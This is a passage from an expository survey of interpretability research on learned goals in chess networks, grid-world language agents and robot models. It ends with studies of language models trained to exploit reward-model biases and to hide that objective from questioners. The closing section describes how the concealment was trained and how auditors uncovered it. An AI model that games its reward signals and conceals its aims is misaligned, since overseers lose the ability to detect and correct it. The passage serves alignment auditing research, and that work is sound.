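Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The results depended heavily on which moves land on the same square, a pattern Cruz uses to label each puzzle. In a "112" puzzle, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the third lands elsewhere. In a "123" puzzle, all three squares differ. L12H12 mattered most in 112 puzzles, especially those ending in checkmate.

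The same pattern mattered later in a line. Patching the fifth move's target had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent's fourth move captures on the square of the third, but hardly any in 11233 puzzles. This suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different depths. The seventh move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead, since patching its target had a small effect and a probe for it did only slightly better than one on a random network.

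Jenner and colleagues had studied one line of play at a time and did not claim that the network compares several. To test whether it does, Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela's probability was split between two first moves, each with a clear continuation. Only about 600 of 4 million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third move's target square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other.

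The network must therefore hold information about both lines, but it need not compare them before the output. Move probabilities add up to one, so lowering the probability of one move raises the probability of the rest. If two moves have a probability of 50% each and a patch lowers the score of one by 1, the other rises to 73%, even if the network evaluated it in isolation. L12H12 handled the two lines separately in these puzzles. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) also report in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* that Leela reasons in parallel, and they connect this with how its output stage scores moves. The network may evaluate several lines in parallel and choose between them only through the final probabilities. Cruz adds that the experiments cannot establish whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

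Cruz also noticed that when the best line ended in checkmate but the network preferred another move, head L12H12 still attended mainly to the squares of the checkmating line.

### Right moves that disappear before the output

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied such cases systematically. They first worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped at a given layer, by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero and passing the result to the network's usual output stage. This technique, called the logit lens, needs no extra training. The moves it produces improve in later layers. In a tournament between the layers, which are numbered from 0 to 14, the readout from layer 10 had a rating of 1082, the one from layer 13 had 1670, and the full network had 2268.

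In some puzzles, however, the right move is on top in a middle layer and then loses its place. In one example, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen, and every other move leaves Black losing:

| Readout | Queen captures on f1 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 0.0% |
| Layer 10 | 59.3% | 0.0% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
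| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". They filtered the Lichess collection much as Jenner and colleagues had, but kept puzzles where the correct first move was the top choice at some earlier layer and not at the output. They also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, so it could follow the winning line if given the first move. They found 8,648 such puzzles, compared with 23,601 that passed the same filter and were solved by the network.

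The right line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles and ends in checkmate in nearly half of them. In 68.3%, the network replaces the right move with a quiet one.

### Whether look-ahead still works in these puzzles

The example also shows why a right move in a middle layer does not establish look-ahead. The queen capture already had 46% after the first layer, where the network has barely begun to combine information across the board. Over three quarters of the right moves in the forgotten puzzles are captures, and a similar share are checks, so a layer that simply ranked captures and checks highly would put many of these moves first.

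Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's target again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Zeroing the single entry in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and in 61.6% of puzzles it had a larger effect than zeroing all the head's other entries. In the queen example, zeroing the entry cut the right move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

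These results show that look-ahead is active, but the right move might have ranked first in the earlier layers without it. Sandmann and colleagues tested this most directly on the 3,781 forgotten puzzles in which the right move still ranked first at layer 13. They cut the look-ahead entry in L12H12 and the corresponding entry in a second head, L13H3. The right move then lost first place in 32.2% of these puzzles, compared with 8.4% when they cut the most active other entry in each head. Look-ahead information can also travel by other routes, so the share of puzzles that depend on it may be higher. For the remaining puzzles, the experiment doesn't show whether the right move ranked first because of look-ahead or a simpler preference.

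The right move still ranks first after the final layer's attention step in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, so in most cases the override happens in the final feed-forward step. That step processes each square separately, so it can't bring in new information from elsewhere on the board.

### What the value head adds

Besides the policy output, the network has a value head, which predicts the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the right move than to the one after the move the network chose.

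The comparison uses two new positions in which the move has already been made, and the network runs afresh on each. It therefore does not show that one part of the network had the answer in the puzzle position while another part failed to use it. In the puzzle position, the value head's average predicted chances are 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. After the right move, the predicted chance of a win rises to 75.6%.

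Sandmann and colleagues show that the low figure for the puzzle position fits the network's own play. If the value head predicts how well this policy will do, its value $V$ for position $s$ should be the average over the moves $m$ that the policy might choose:

$$V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\, V(s \to m).$$

$V(s \to m)$ is the value after move $m$, seen from the same player's side. The sum gives a 23.0% chance of a win, close to the direct prediction of 21.6%. The correct move contributes 12.8 percentage points, because the policy gives it an average probability of 16.9% and the chance of winning after it is about 75.7%. The 97.0% thus shows that the network can recognise a good move after it has been played, and the two outputs do not contradict each other in the puzzle position.

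### Steering against caution

Since the network tended to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play caused the override. To measure such preferences, they used scores from an older version of the chess engine Stockfish, whose programmers had written separate formulas for features such as king safety and threats. For a feature $c$, the network's preference is the average change in its score over the moves the network might make:

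$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,\big[c(\text{position after } m) - c(\text{current position})\big].$$

If a quiet move improves the player's protection from threats by 20 points and a sacrifice worsens it by 40, a network that gives these moves probabilities of 70% and 30% has a preference of $0.7 \times 20 - 0.3 \times 40 = 2$. At 90% and 10% the preference would be 14, so a higher number means more caution. On ordinary game positions, the readouts from later layers increasingly favoured safe moves over aggressive ones.

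To change this preference, the researchers calculated its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activations would raise $\Delta c$ fastest at the output. They averaged the gradient over 10,000 positions from ordinary games and over all 64 squares, and scaled it to length 1. The result is a single steering vector $v$ for each feature and layer, which they added at every square:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, N v,$$

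where $N$ is the average size of the activations in that layer. A negative $\alpha$ makes the network less cautious.

The best setting used the feature for the opponent's threats in layer 13 with $\alpha = -0.5$. The researchers chose it on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%. The network newly solved 519 puzzles but failed 129 it had solved before. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose it, after the few that were also in the general set were excluded. Random vectors helped far less.

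The vector was built to make the network choose less cautious moves, so the shift towards aggression was expected. How often the network ranked the right move first is more informative. The researchers calculated the vector without using any puzzles and added the same one in every position, so it can't have supplied the right moves. The network must already have ranked the right move well among the risky ones.

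On the general set, steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Together with the totals, these percentages imply that about 450 of the 10,000 puzzles were forgotten and that nearly half of the 519 newly solved ones had never been solved at any layer. A general push towards risky moves will solve some puzzles because risky moves are so often the answer.

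Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the vector just promoted captures, checks and sacrifices. Features that better distinguish such moves tended to give better steering vectors, but the vector for the opponent's threats outperformed this trend's prediction by more than any of the other 30 features did. The researchers also steered at layer 2 and followed the effect through the network. In the forgotten puzzles that this steering recovered, about three quarters of the right move's gain in log odds arose in the final layer. This supports the idea that steering weakens the override, although they have not established how the override works.

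### Why active look-ahead need not decide the move

A simple model shows how look-ahead can influence the output without determining the move. Suppose that the network chooses between a sacrifice and a quiet move, and that the log odds of the sacrifice are the sum of a contribution from look-ahead and one from caution. The numbers are invented:

| Intervention | Look-ahead | Caution | Log odds of the sacrifice | Probability of the sacrifice |
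|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | −3 | −1 | 27% |
| Ablate look-ahead | 0 | −3 | −3 | 5% |
| Ablate caution | +2 | 0 | +2 | 88% |

Ablating look-ahead lowers the log odds by 2, slightly more than the average effect of patching the third move's square in Leela. Yet the quiet move is the top choice with or without look-ahead. In the corridor example at the start, recording only the agent's step hid the influence of an important unit. An experimenter needs to record the log odds as well as the chosen action, because the log odds alone would not show that look-ahead leaves the choice unchanged here.

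In the model, adding 3 to the log odds from an unrelated source of aggression would have the same effect as removing the caution, so a successful steering vector doesn't prove that caution was the original cause.

Someone who found the look-ahead and concluded that the network always plays the move it calculates will win would therefore predict the wrong move in every forgotten puzzle. The learned objective depends on how the network combines its look-ahead with everything else that affects the output.

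The training objective doesn't explain the override. Leela's policy learned to predict how often its external search would explore each move. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles with the settings used to generate the training data. It spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move, and visited that move most in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have been rewarded for the sacrifice. The complete engine, with its default settings and a budget of 2,048 positions, also plays the right move in 99.1% of the puzzles, but a policy that runs without external search doesn't get that correction.

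The network may be cautious because it estimates that sacrifices usually fail, not because it has acquired safety as a second goal. Suppose only 1 in 50 sacrifices of a certain kind works, and the network's look-ahead is ten times as likely to predict a win when the sacrifice works as when it doesn't. When the look-ahead predicts a win, the odds that the sacrifice works are $\frac{1}{49} \times 10$, a probability of about 17%. A network that correctly took both facts into account would still usually play the quiet move. As with the mouse that ignored the cheese, we can't tell from a change in behaviour whether the experimenter has altered a preference or a belief.

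### How the choice of puzzles shapes the conclusions

Every position in a puzzle collection has a winning move, and that move is often a sacrifice. Caution that is sensible in ordinary games therefore looks like a mistake far more often in puzzles than it would in a normal sample of positions. The gains from steering were also measured on puzzles, so they don't show that a less cautious network would play better chess.

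The researchers selected the forgotten puzzles by the final layer's failure, so it solves none of them by definition, while layer 13 ranks the right first move highest in 43.7%. They selected the solved set by the final layer's success, so it scores 100% there and layer 13 scores 76.7%. Across both sets, the final layer finds the right move in 73% of puzzles and layer 13 in 68%. The final layer also adds about 600 rating points in the tournament, so it helps overall even though it discards thousands of correct solutions.

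The choice of puzzles limits the evidence for look-ahead too. Jenner and colleagues kept only difficult puzzles that Leela solved, so their results do not show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. Their filter also favoured sacrifices, raising the share of puzzles whose first two moves land on the same square from 47% to 83%. The effects were weaker in the other 17%, where the look-ahead entry in L12H12 mattered less than the head's remaining entries combined.

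Excluding puzzles that Leela failed was reasonable, because an experimenter who doesn't know which line the network is looking ahead along doesn't know which squares to patch. The forgotten puzzles only partly fill this gap, since they are failures in which the right line was still present. If the network sometimes chooses a bad move because it looks ahead along a bad line, neither set of puzzles would reveal it. An experimenter could check for this by taking random positions from ordinary games, starting each line with the move Leela chooses, and letting Leela supply the moves that follow for both sides. Patching the third move's target square would then test whether the network looks ahead along that line, even when the line is bad.

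## A language model and a robot model that are told their goals

The agents in the previous sections learned their goals in training, so experimenters had to infer them. Language models and many robot models are also given a goal in words with each task. An experimenter can change that goal by rewriting a sentence, trace how the network represents it, and see where habits from training lead the agent to pursue something else.

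### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, on grids written as text with one token per square. They explained the symbols in the prompt and told the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model wrote out its reasoning and then output one move (up, down, left or right). The grids were 7 to 15 squares on each side and ranged from open floor to mazes. About 87% of the moves were on a shortest path to the goal, but only 67% were in the densest mazes.

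Moving the coin in CoinRun revealed the agent's habit of going right. To look for similar habits, Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes preserve the grid's size, the density of its walls and the length of the shortest path. Across 300 pairs of grids, none significantly changed the agent's performance. However, the test compares averages, so it could miss a habit of heading for one corner. If the original goals already lay in all directions equally often, such a habit would help in as many of the transformed grids as it hurt, and would not show up in the average.

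The agent tended to go for keys. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short paths and a key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. This figure shows a preference only if the agent would otherwise take each path half the time. The agent also succeeded slightly less often with the key present (71.4% against 75.5%), but the difference could easily be chance.

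Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games. The prompt may also contribute, because it explains at length how keys and doors work and stresses that the agent must get the key before it can open a door. Removing this passage, or replacing the key with a useless object that has a neutral name, would help separate the two explanations.

### Whether the agent acts on a mistaken map

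The model may make a wrong move because it represents the grid incorrectly, rather than because it has a different goal, so Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the activations just before the model starts its reasoning. Given these activations and a square's coordinates, the probe predicts whether the square contains a wall, open floor, the agent or the goal. It classified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% in 11-by-11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe on grids of that size. The probe usually found the goal but also marked neighbouring squares as the goal, and it often missed walls. The position it rated most likely for the agent or the goal was less than two steps off on average.

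The researchers then worked out the best moves on the decoded map. Suppose the goal is two squares to the right of the agent, but the map shows it one row higher. Moving up would be a mistake in the real grid but a good move on the map. On average, 57.9% of the agent's errors were good moves on the decoded map. The share ranged from 37.4% in the densest mazes to 88.4% in grids with few walls.

This doesn't show that the agent was acting on this map. If the map were exactly what the agent believed, more of its moves should be optimal on the map than in the real grid, but 82.5% were optimal on the map and about 87% in the real grid. Arghal and colleagues attribute the difference to the way they reduced a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. Allowing several candidate positions did explain more moves, but it would do so for any map, because more moves then count as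 optimal.

The probe might also be picking up the agent's intended move. In the training data that move usually points towards the goal, so the probe could use it to help locate the goal. If the agent then intended a wrong move, the decoded goal would shift in the same direction, and the agent would appear to have moved sensibly on a mistaken map. The activations do contain some information about the next move. A separate decoder predicted it 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% over the same interval.

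Activation patching could show whether the agent uses the map. Arghal and colleagues tested this on pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves. They copied activations at the grid's tokens, at only the changed squares, or at the tokens just before or just after the reasoning. Patching one layer at a time never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once did change the move when applied at the grid's tokens or at the token immediately before the answer. In 144 control patches between grids that required the same move, the move stayed the same.

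The successful patches reveal little about the map. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens gives the rest of the network much the same information as showing it the other grid, and replacing every layer just before the answer nearly copies the answer. Arghal and colleagues interpret the failed patches as a sign that the information is spread across layers. Patches made after the reasoning may instead have failed because the network still had access to the original move in its written reasoning.

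### Readable information that a network does not use

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, give an extreme example of the gap between what a probe can read and what a network uses. They trained a network to predict the next state of a pendulum from its current state. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the activations almost without error ($R^2 = 1.00$). They then took the probe's direction $\hat{u}$, scaled to length 1, and replaced the component of the activations along it with the value from another state $s'$:

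$$h' = h(s) + \hat{u}\,\big(\hat{u}^\top h(s') - \hat{u}^\top h(s)\big).$$

Their measure $\tau$ is the correlation between the resulting change in the prediction and the difference in energy between the two states. It would be close to 1 if the prediction followed the inserted energy, but it was −0.01. The pendulum's angle and speed determine its energy, so the probe can recover the energy from activations that encode the state, but the network can predict the next state from the angle and speed without using the energy.

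As a comparison, Liao and Cao applied the same edit to a readout of the pendulum's turning point from the same frozen activations. The turning point depends on the energy, and $\tau$ for this readout was 0.97. They conclude that the training objective determines whether a network uses a quantity. The result is more convincing as evidence that the edit changed the encoded energy, since this readout was not part of the original prediction. They found the same pattern in Poseidon-B, a model of fluid flow with 158 million parameters. A second copy of the energy elsewhere in the activations could hide an effect, but replacing up to 16 directions at once made no difference either.

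They also describe twelve networks in which a probe read the relevant quantity perfectly. Six of the networks relied on a shortcut instead of that quantity, and the intervention distinguished them from the other six, which the probe could not do. When the shortcut stopped working, the six that relied on it had an accuracy of 14%, while the others scored 100%.

The failed patches in GPT-OSS-20B don't show that its map is similarly unused, because Arghal and colleagues replaced all the activations at the chosen tokens, while Liao and Cao changed only what their probe read. A test closer to Liao and Cao's would change only the decoded position of the goal, but this is harder with a nonlinear probe because it doesn't give a single direction to overwrite.

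### A robot model that does what it is told not to do

OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs a robot arm's next movement. It builds on the language model Llama 2 and produces each movement as a series of action tokens, one per dimension. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) studied a version fine-tuned on LIBERO-Goal, a simulated benchmark with ten tasks. All ten take place in the same scene, so the robot can identify its task only from the instruction. The robot completed 78% of ordinary tasks.

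The researchers then gave the robot prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". It carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs (79%) and completed no task in the other 25. In 92 cases with matching tasks and starting states, it did the task 76 times when forbidden and 81 times when asked. The rate was 5 percentage points lower when the task was forbidden (95% confidence interval from 14 points lower to 3 points higher), so the prohibition may have had a small effect.

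None of the ten instructions used in fine-tuning contained a negation, so "do the task that the instruction names" fitted the training examples as well as "do what the instruction asks". Srivastava and Aqlan describe the result as goal misgeneralisation. That description is accurate if the robot can obey prohibitions, and it arguably can, since it could obey any of them by standing still.

A linear detector applied to the network distinguished the word "not" from neutral words of the same length with perfect accuracy in layer 4 and 76% accuracy in layer 28, where guessing would give 50%. A probe for the goal gave the named task a probability of at least 0.73 through layer 28, whether the instruction was to do it, to please do it or not to do it. Naming a different task lowered this probability to 0.05 or less. Like the pendulum's energy, the negation could be decoded from the network but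 had no detectable effect on what the network did.

The goal probe also predicted poorly what the robot would do when a task was forbidden. It flagged all 95 runs in which the robot did the forbidden task, but also all 25 in which the robot did nothing. In other runs, the researchers changed the instruction partway through, and the robot followed the new one only 35% of the time. The probe was useful in these runs, but a probe given only the camera image and the instruction, without the network's activations, did about as well. *ReSteer* (2026) reports that once a robot has begun to change the scene, a classifier can identify the task from the robot model's visual activations alone. A goal probe used late in a run may therefore be detecting the state of the scene rather than the robot's goal.

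### Where an edit to the goal must act

To find where OpenVLA represents its goal, Srivastava and Aqlan ran it on the same image with two instructions, $c$ and $d$, and copied activations from the run with $d$ into the run with $c$. They measured the effect on the first action token as

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_c}{\mathrm{LD}_d - \mathrm{LD}_c},$$

where LD is the difference between the network's scores for the two competing tokens. A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that the network responded as if the instruction had been $d$.

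Patching the instruction's tokens gave 0.94 at layer 8, 0.69 at layer 12, and 0.18 from layer 16 onward. Patching the last token of the prompt gave 0.04 at layer 8 and reached 0.77 from layer 16 onward. The information that determines the first action token therefore moves from the instruction's tokens to the end of the prompt between layers 12 and 16.

The researchers then tried to make the robot do a different task in full runs without changing the written instruction. They edited the model using either patches from a run with the other task's instruction or fixed steering vectors averaged over other episodes.

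| Edit | Layer | Action tokens it can redirect | Runs redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector at the instruction's tokens | 8 | All | 12 of 18 |
| Patch at the last prompt token, before the first action token | 16 | The first | 0 of 18 |
| Patch at all text tokens, before the first action token | 16 | Mainly the first | 0 of 18 |
| Various fixed vectors, most of them added at every action token | 12–20 | Depends on the vector | 0 of 122 |
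| Patch at every action token | 16 | All | 7 of 18 |
| Patch at every action token | 24 | All | 15 of 18 |

The timing matters because OpenVLA produces its action tokens one after another. Each new token is processed from the bottom layer up, and every layer can use the activations of all earlier tokens. If an edit changes the instruction's tokens at layer 8, every action token picks up the changed goal from them in the layers above. A patch at the last prompt token at layer 16 changes only the first action token. On single images, this patch moved the first dimension of the movement 95% of the way to the other task's value, but moved the other five by at most 4%, because the later action tokens still followed the original instruction. Patching all the text at layer 16 doesn't fix this, because the later action tokens can still pick up the original goal in the layers below.

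Fixed vectors failed after the transition even when the researchers added them at every action token. A likely reason is that the later layers represent a movement that suits the current image, while the earlier ones represent which task to do. The task stays the same throughout a run, but the right movement changes from moment to moment, so an average over other episodes can't supply it. The late patches that succeeded used fresh activations at each step, taken from a run on the same image with the other instruction.

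The 12 successes at layer 8 are better evidence about the goal than the highest success rate, which came from layer 24. The layer 8 vector came from other episodes, and the network had to compute the movements from what the camera showed. Layer 24 is three quarters of the way through the network, and a patch there largely copies the movement that the network would have made under the other instruction. Editing the next-action channels in the Sokoban agent was also effective but gave similarly weak evidence about the goal.

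Three other robot models show a similar division between layers. In *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, Swann, Papillon and colleagues (2026) patched activations between scenes in which two objects had swapped places. In the early and middle layers, the token for the object's name determined which object the robot went for. In later layers, patching other text tokens redirected the movement to a different location, and in π0.5 the image tokens also carried information about the location. The patching tests covered only the first moment of each run.

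The layer numbers don't carry over from one model to another. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) found that language affected GR00T N1.7's action module mostly in its early layers, but π0.5's in both the earliest and some later layers. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a word such as "left" had one of the largest effects on the action, even though it barely changed the overall pattern of activations. The study used recorded demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether a robot would have gone to a different object.

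Other experiments fit the same account of timing and position. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) reports successfully transferring a goal to π0, a predecessor of π0.5. The researchers replaced the instruction with blanks and added a vector representing the task at the text tokens in every layer, and the robot completed over 80% of its tasks. This edit acted early, and no written instruction conflicted with it.

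Editing a model at a single output token can change its behavior if that token determines what the model does next. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), a vector added at the first token made a navigation model write out its reasoning before acting, without changing the task it pursued. In unfamiliar visual conditions, the model did this 3% of the time without the vector and 20% to 100% of the time with it, depending on the vector's strength. Random vectors left the rate at 3% or less.

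The choice of which tokens to patch can also determine the result in models that don't control a robot. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) studied vision-language models answering questions about images that contradict the models' priors. Patching every token changed 60% to 84% of the answers, while patching only the text tokens changed at most 2%.

### What eighteen runs can rule out

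An edit that redirected none of 18 runs may still work occasionally. If its true success rate is $p$, the probability of 18 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{18}$. For an edit that works one time in ten, this is 15%, so such a result would not be surprising. Srivastava and Aqlan use a 95% confidence interval whose upper end, after no successes in $n$ runs, is

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2}.$$

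For $n = 18$ this gives 18%. An edit with that success rate would fail 18 times in a row only about 3% of the time.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but most sets of 18 runs covered three pairs of tasks, in both directions, from three starting states. Results can depend heavily on the pair. When the researchers changed the written instruction partway through, the robot followed the new one in all 24 runs for one pair and in none of 24 for another. If the pair and direction entirely determined whether an edit worked, 18 runs would provide only six independent results, and the upper limit would be 39%.

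Pooling all 158 failures would lower the limit to about 2%, but they come from several different edits, one of which might work more often than the others. The difference between 12 successes and none is still far too large to attribute to chance. The difference between 12 and 15 successes could be due to chance, since the intervals for those success rates overlap (44% to 84% and 61% to 94%).

### Steering the path without changing the goal

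Many edits to robot models change how the robot moves but not its goal. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) steered OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant of OpenVLA, during a task that begins with picking up a white mug. They applied the edit in the last layer each time the model planned a new movement. After 2.4 seconds, the arm was 11.8 cm from the white mug without steering, 20 cm with steering away from it, and 9 cm with steering towards it. Steering towards a second mug brought the arm 2.8 cm closer to the second mug, but the robot still headed for the white one.

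The direction of the edit also mattered. Jeong and colleagues calculated how changing the activations would alter the model's output movement, and chose the direction that their probe predicted would change the distance most. Steering along the direction of an ordinary probe for the current position had weaker effects and sometimes moved the arm the wrong way.

Even an edit meant to change only a robot's path can keep it from reaching its goal. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that steering with a constant strength raised a robot's arm as intended but often made the robot fail its task. Adjusting the strength during the run kept the arm high and let the robot finish. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) instead shifts the activations towards those of earlier successful runs. This is meant to improve the robot's performance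 on its existing task, so a higher success rate does not show that its goal has changed.

### When a learned place overrides the instruction

In LIBERO-Goal, the robot has to use the instruction because the scene is always the same. In the related benchmark LIBERO-Object, each scene has one usual target, so a robot can succeed in training without using the instruction. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) kept these scenes unchanged but asked for a different object. Four robot models went for the original target in 86.5% to 98.3% of runs, although probes could accurately read the newly requested object from their activations. Two of the models behaved similarly on real robots.

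The robot could be going to a place it has learned to associate with the scene or with the object's name. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, point out that LIBERO-Object always puts the requested object in one of two places, so a robot that has learned where each object usually stands may go to the original target because the new object used to stand there. To separate the two explanations, they chose objects whose usual places differed. OpenVLA-OFT went to the original target's place in all 100 runs, while π0 went to the newly requested object's usual place in 197 of 200.

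Zhang and colleagues also swapped the requested object with another one, much as Langosco and colleagues had moved the coin. π0.5 usually went to the requested object's old place. It reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs, not counting cases in which the object had landed in another target's usual place. To find out why, they blocked connections inside the network without changing its weights. The instruction can influence the movement through the image tokens, by helping the network find the named object in the picture, or it can influence the movement directly.

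| Connections blocked | Runs in which π0.5 reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 |
| From the instruction to the image | 0 of 200 |
| From the instruction directly to the movement | 64 of 200 |
| Both | 4 of 200 |

The network was finding the moved object and using its position, but the direct connection often overrode this and pulled the arm towards the object's old place. When the objects were in their usual places, blocking the direct connection did no harm, and the robot reached the right object in 199 of 200 runs. In those runs, both routes through the network led the arm to the same place, just as both goals led the agent to the same place in CoinRun's training levels.

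Removing the habit was not enough, however, since the robot still missed the moved object in 136 of 200 runs. Zhang and colleagues therefore also strengthened the route through the image. The model generates a movement by repeatedly adjusting random numbers, and they replaced each adjustment $v$ with

$$\tilde{v} = v + 5v_g - v_d.$$

Here $v_g$ and $v_d$ are the contributions of the image route and the direct route, which they measured by blocking each in turn. Over all ten tasks, the method raised the share of runs in which the robot reached the moved object from 22.0% to 52.6%, while success on the original LIBERO tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. They chose the factors 5 and 1 using some of the same tasks and starting states they later used for testing, which may make the result look slightly better than it is. The method did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name did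 not lead the network to the right part of the image.

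## Language models with a planted objective and audits of released models

Nobody knew for certain what objectives the agents discussed so far had learned. Langosco and colleagues, for example, inferred from their tests that their CoinRun agent had learned to move right, but they couldn't check this against a known answer. Researchers can get round this problem by deliberately training an objective into a model and asking auditors who don't know it to find it. They can mark an auditor's answer as right or wrong only when the objective has been planted in this way. Researchers often call these models "model organisms".

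Researchers also need to check that the model learned the planted objective before using that objective to score an audit, because the model may have learned a different one, as in the maze with the red doors.

### A model trained to please its graders

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested human auditors on a language model whose planted objective was to exploit the biases of reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the audited model was trained and repeats the training with the open model Llama 3.3 70B.

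The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favouring chocolate in recipes, needless decimal places and reminders to vote. They then rewarded the model for exploiting most of these biases, and finally trained it to conceal this objective when questioned. Concealment also served the objective, because one supposed bias was to give very low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training might affect a model's behaviour.

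To check what the model had learned, the researchers left a few of the biases out of the reward training. A model that had learned only a list of rewarded habits would not be expected to start exploiting these, but exploitation of the omitted biases rose in both the original and the replication. In the replication, a version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers generalised worse to the omitted biases than one trained on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. Although both versions had the same documents and intended objective, they apparently learned different objectives.

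### How auditors uncovered it

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams examined the original model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

Prompting alone revealed a little. The model would not confess in its role as an assistant, but auditors can also have a model write the user's next message, or continue a text that describes the assistant in the third person. According to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, Marks and colleagues found that 1.2% of samples from the user's side and 11.4% of third-person samples revealed something about the biases. Samples are cheap, so low rates can be enough. If samples are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 user messages is revealing is

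$$1 - 0.988^{100} \approx 70\%,$$

and 20 third-person samples give 91%. The auditor still has to recognise the revealing sample. The third-person prompt that the replication gives as an example also mentions chocolate in recipes, so its author must already have noticed a symptom. In the replication, both methods revealed almost nothing once the model had learned to conceal its objective.

Comparing tools is easier when the game can be played many times, but people can't replay it once they know the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic therefore gave the task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search the model's training data by meaning and use tools that read its activations. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs. It often fixated on early ideas, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the rate to 42%. Both the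 training-data search and the activation tools were key to finding the objective. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so the rates may be higher than they would be on a new model.

A search that turns up documents about biased reward models shows what the researchers trained the model on, which is most of the answer in this auditing game, but it doesn't show that the model adopted the objective. Activations can show that. To examine them, Marks and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a large set. But its training data also included the synthetic documents, so it could learn a feature for the concept the auditors were looking for.

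Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues tried an autoencoder trained without the documents that describe their model's biases. One of its features was active on those documents and also when the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending films or by adding decimal places. In the original Llama model, the same feature is active mainly on technical and scientific text. The researchers are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team, which would have had to work out what connects decimal places with film recommendations.

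### Suppressing the planted objective

Researchers at Anthropic also intervened on the activations of the original model. They decomposed its activations into 10 million features, again using training data that included the synthetic documents, and found one that represented the supposed biases. It was active in all 100 short prompts laid out as a conversation with an assistant, although most had nothing to do with any bias. Without that layout, it was active in only one of the 100. The researchers then suppressed this feature and several related ones:

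| Request | Biased response | Without suppression | With suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a one-line poem | Adds a verse about the poem itself | 48% | 12% |
| Name some top law schools | Adds advice to call the emergency services | 42% | 6% |
| Name some top law schools | Adds a reminder to vote | 56% | 0% |
| Name the best soup ingredient in one word | "Chocolate" | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

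The added verse and the emergency advice were among the biases that the researchers had left out of the reward training, so the model was using what the documents had taught it about reward models, not just repeating rewarded habits. "Vegetables" is a sensible answer, which suggests that the suppression didn't simply disrupt the network.

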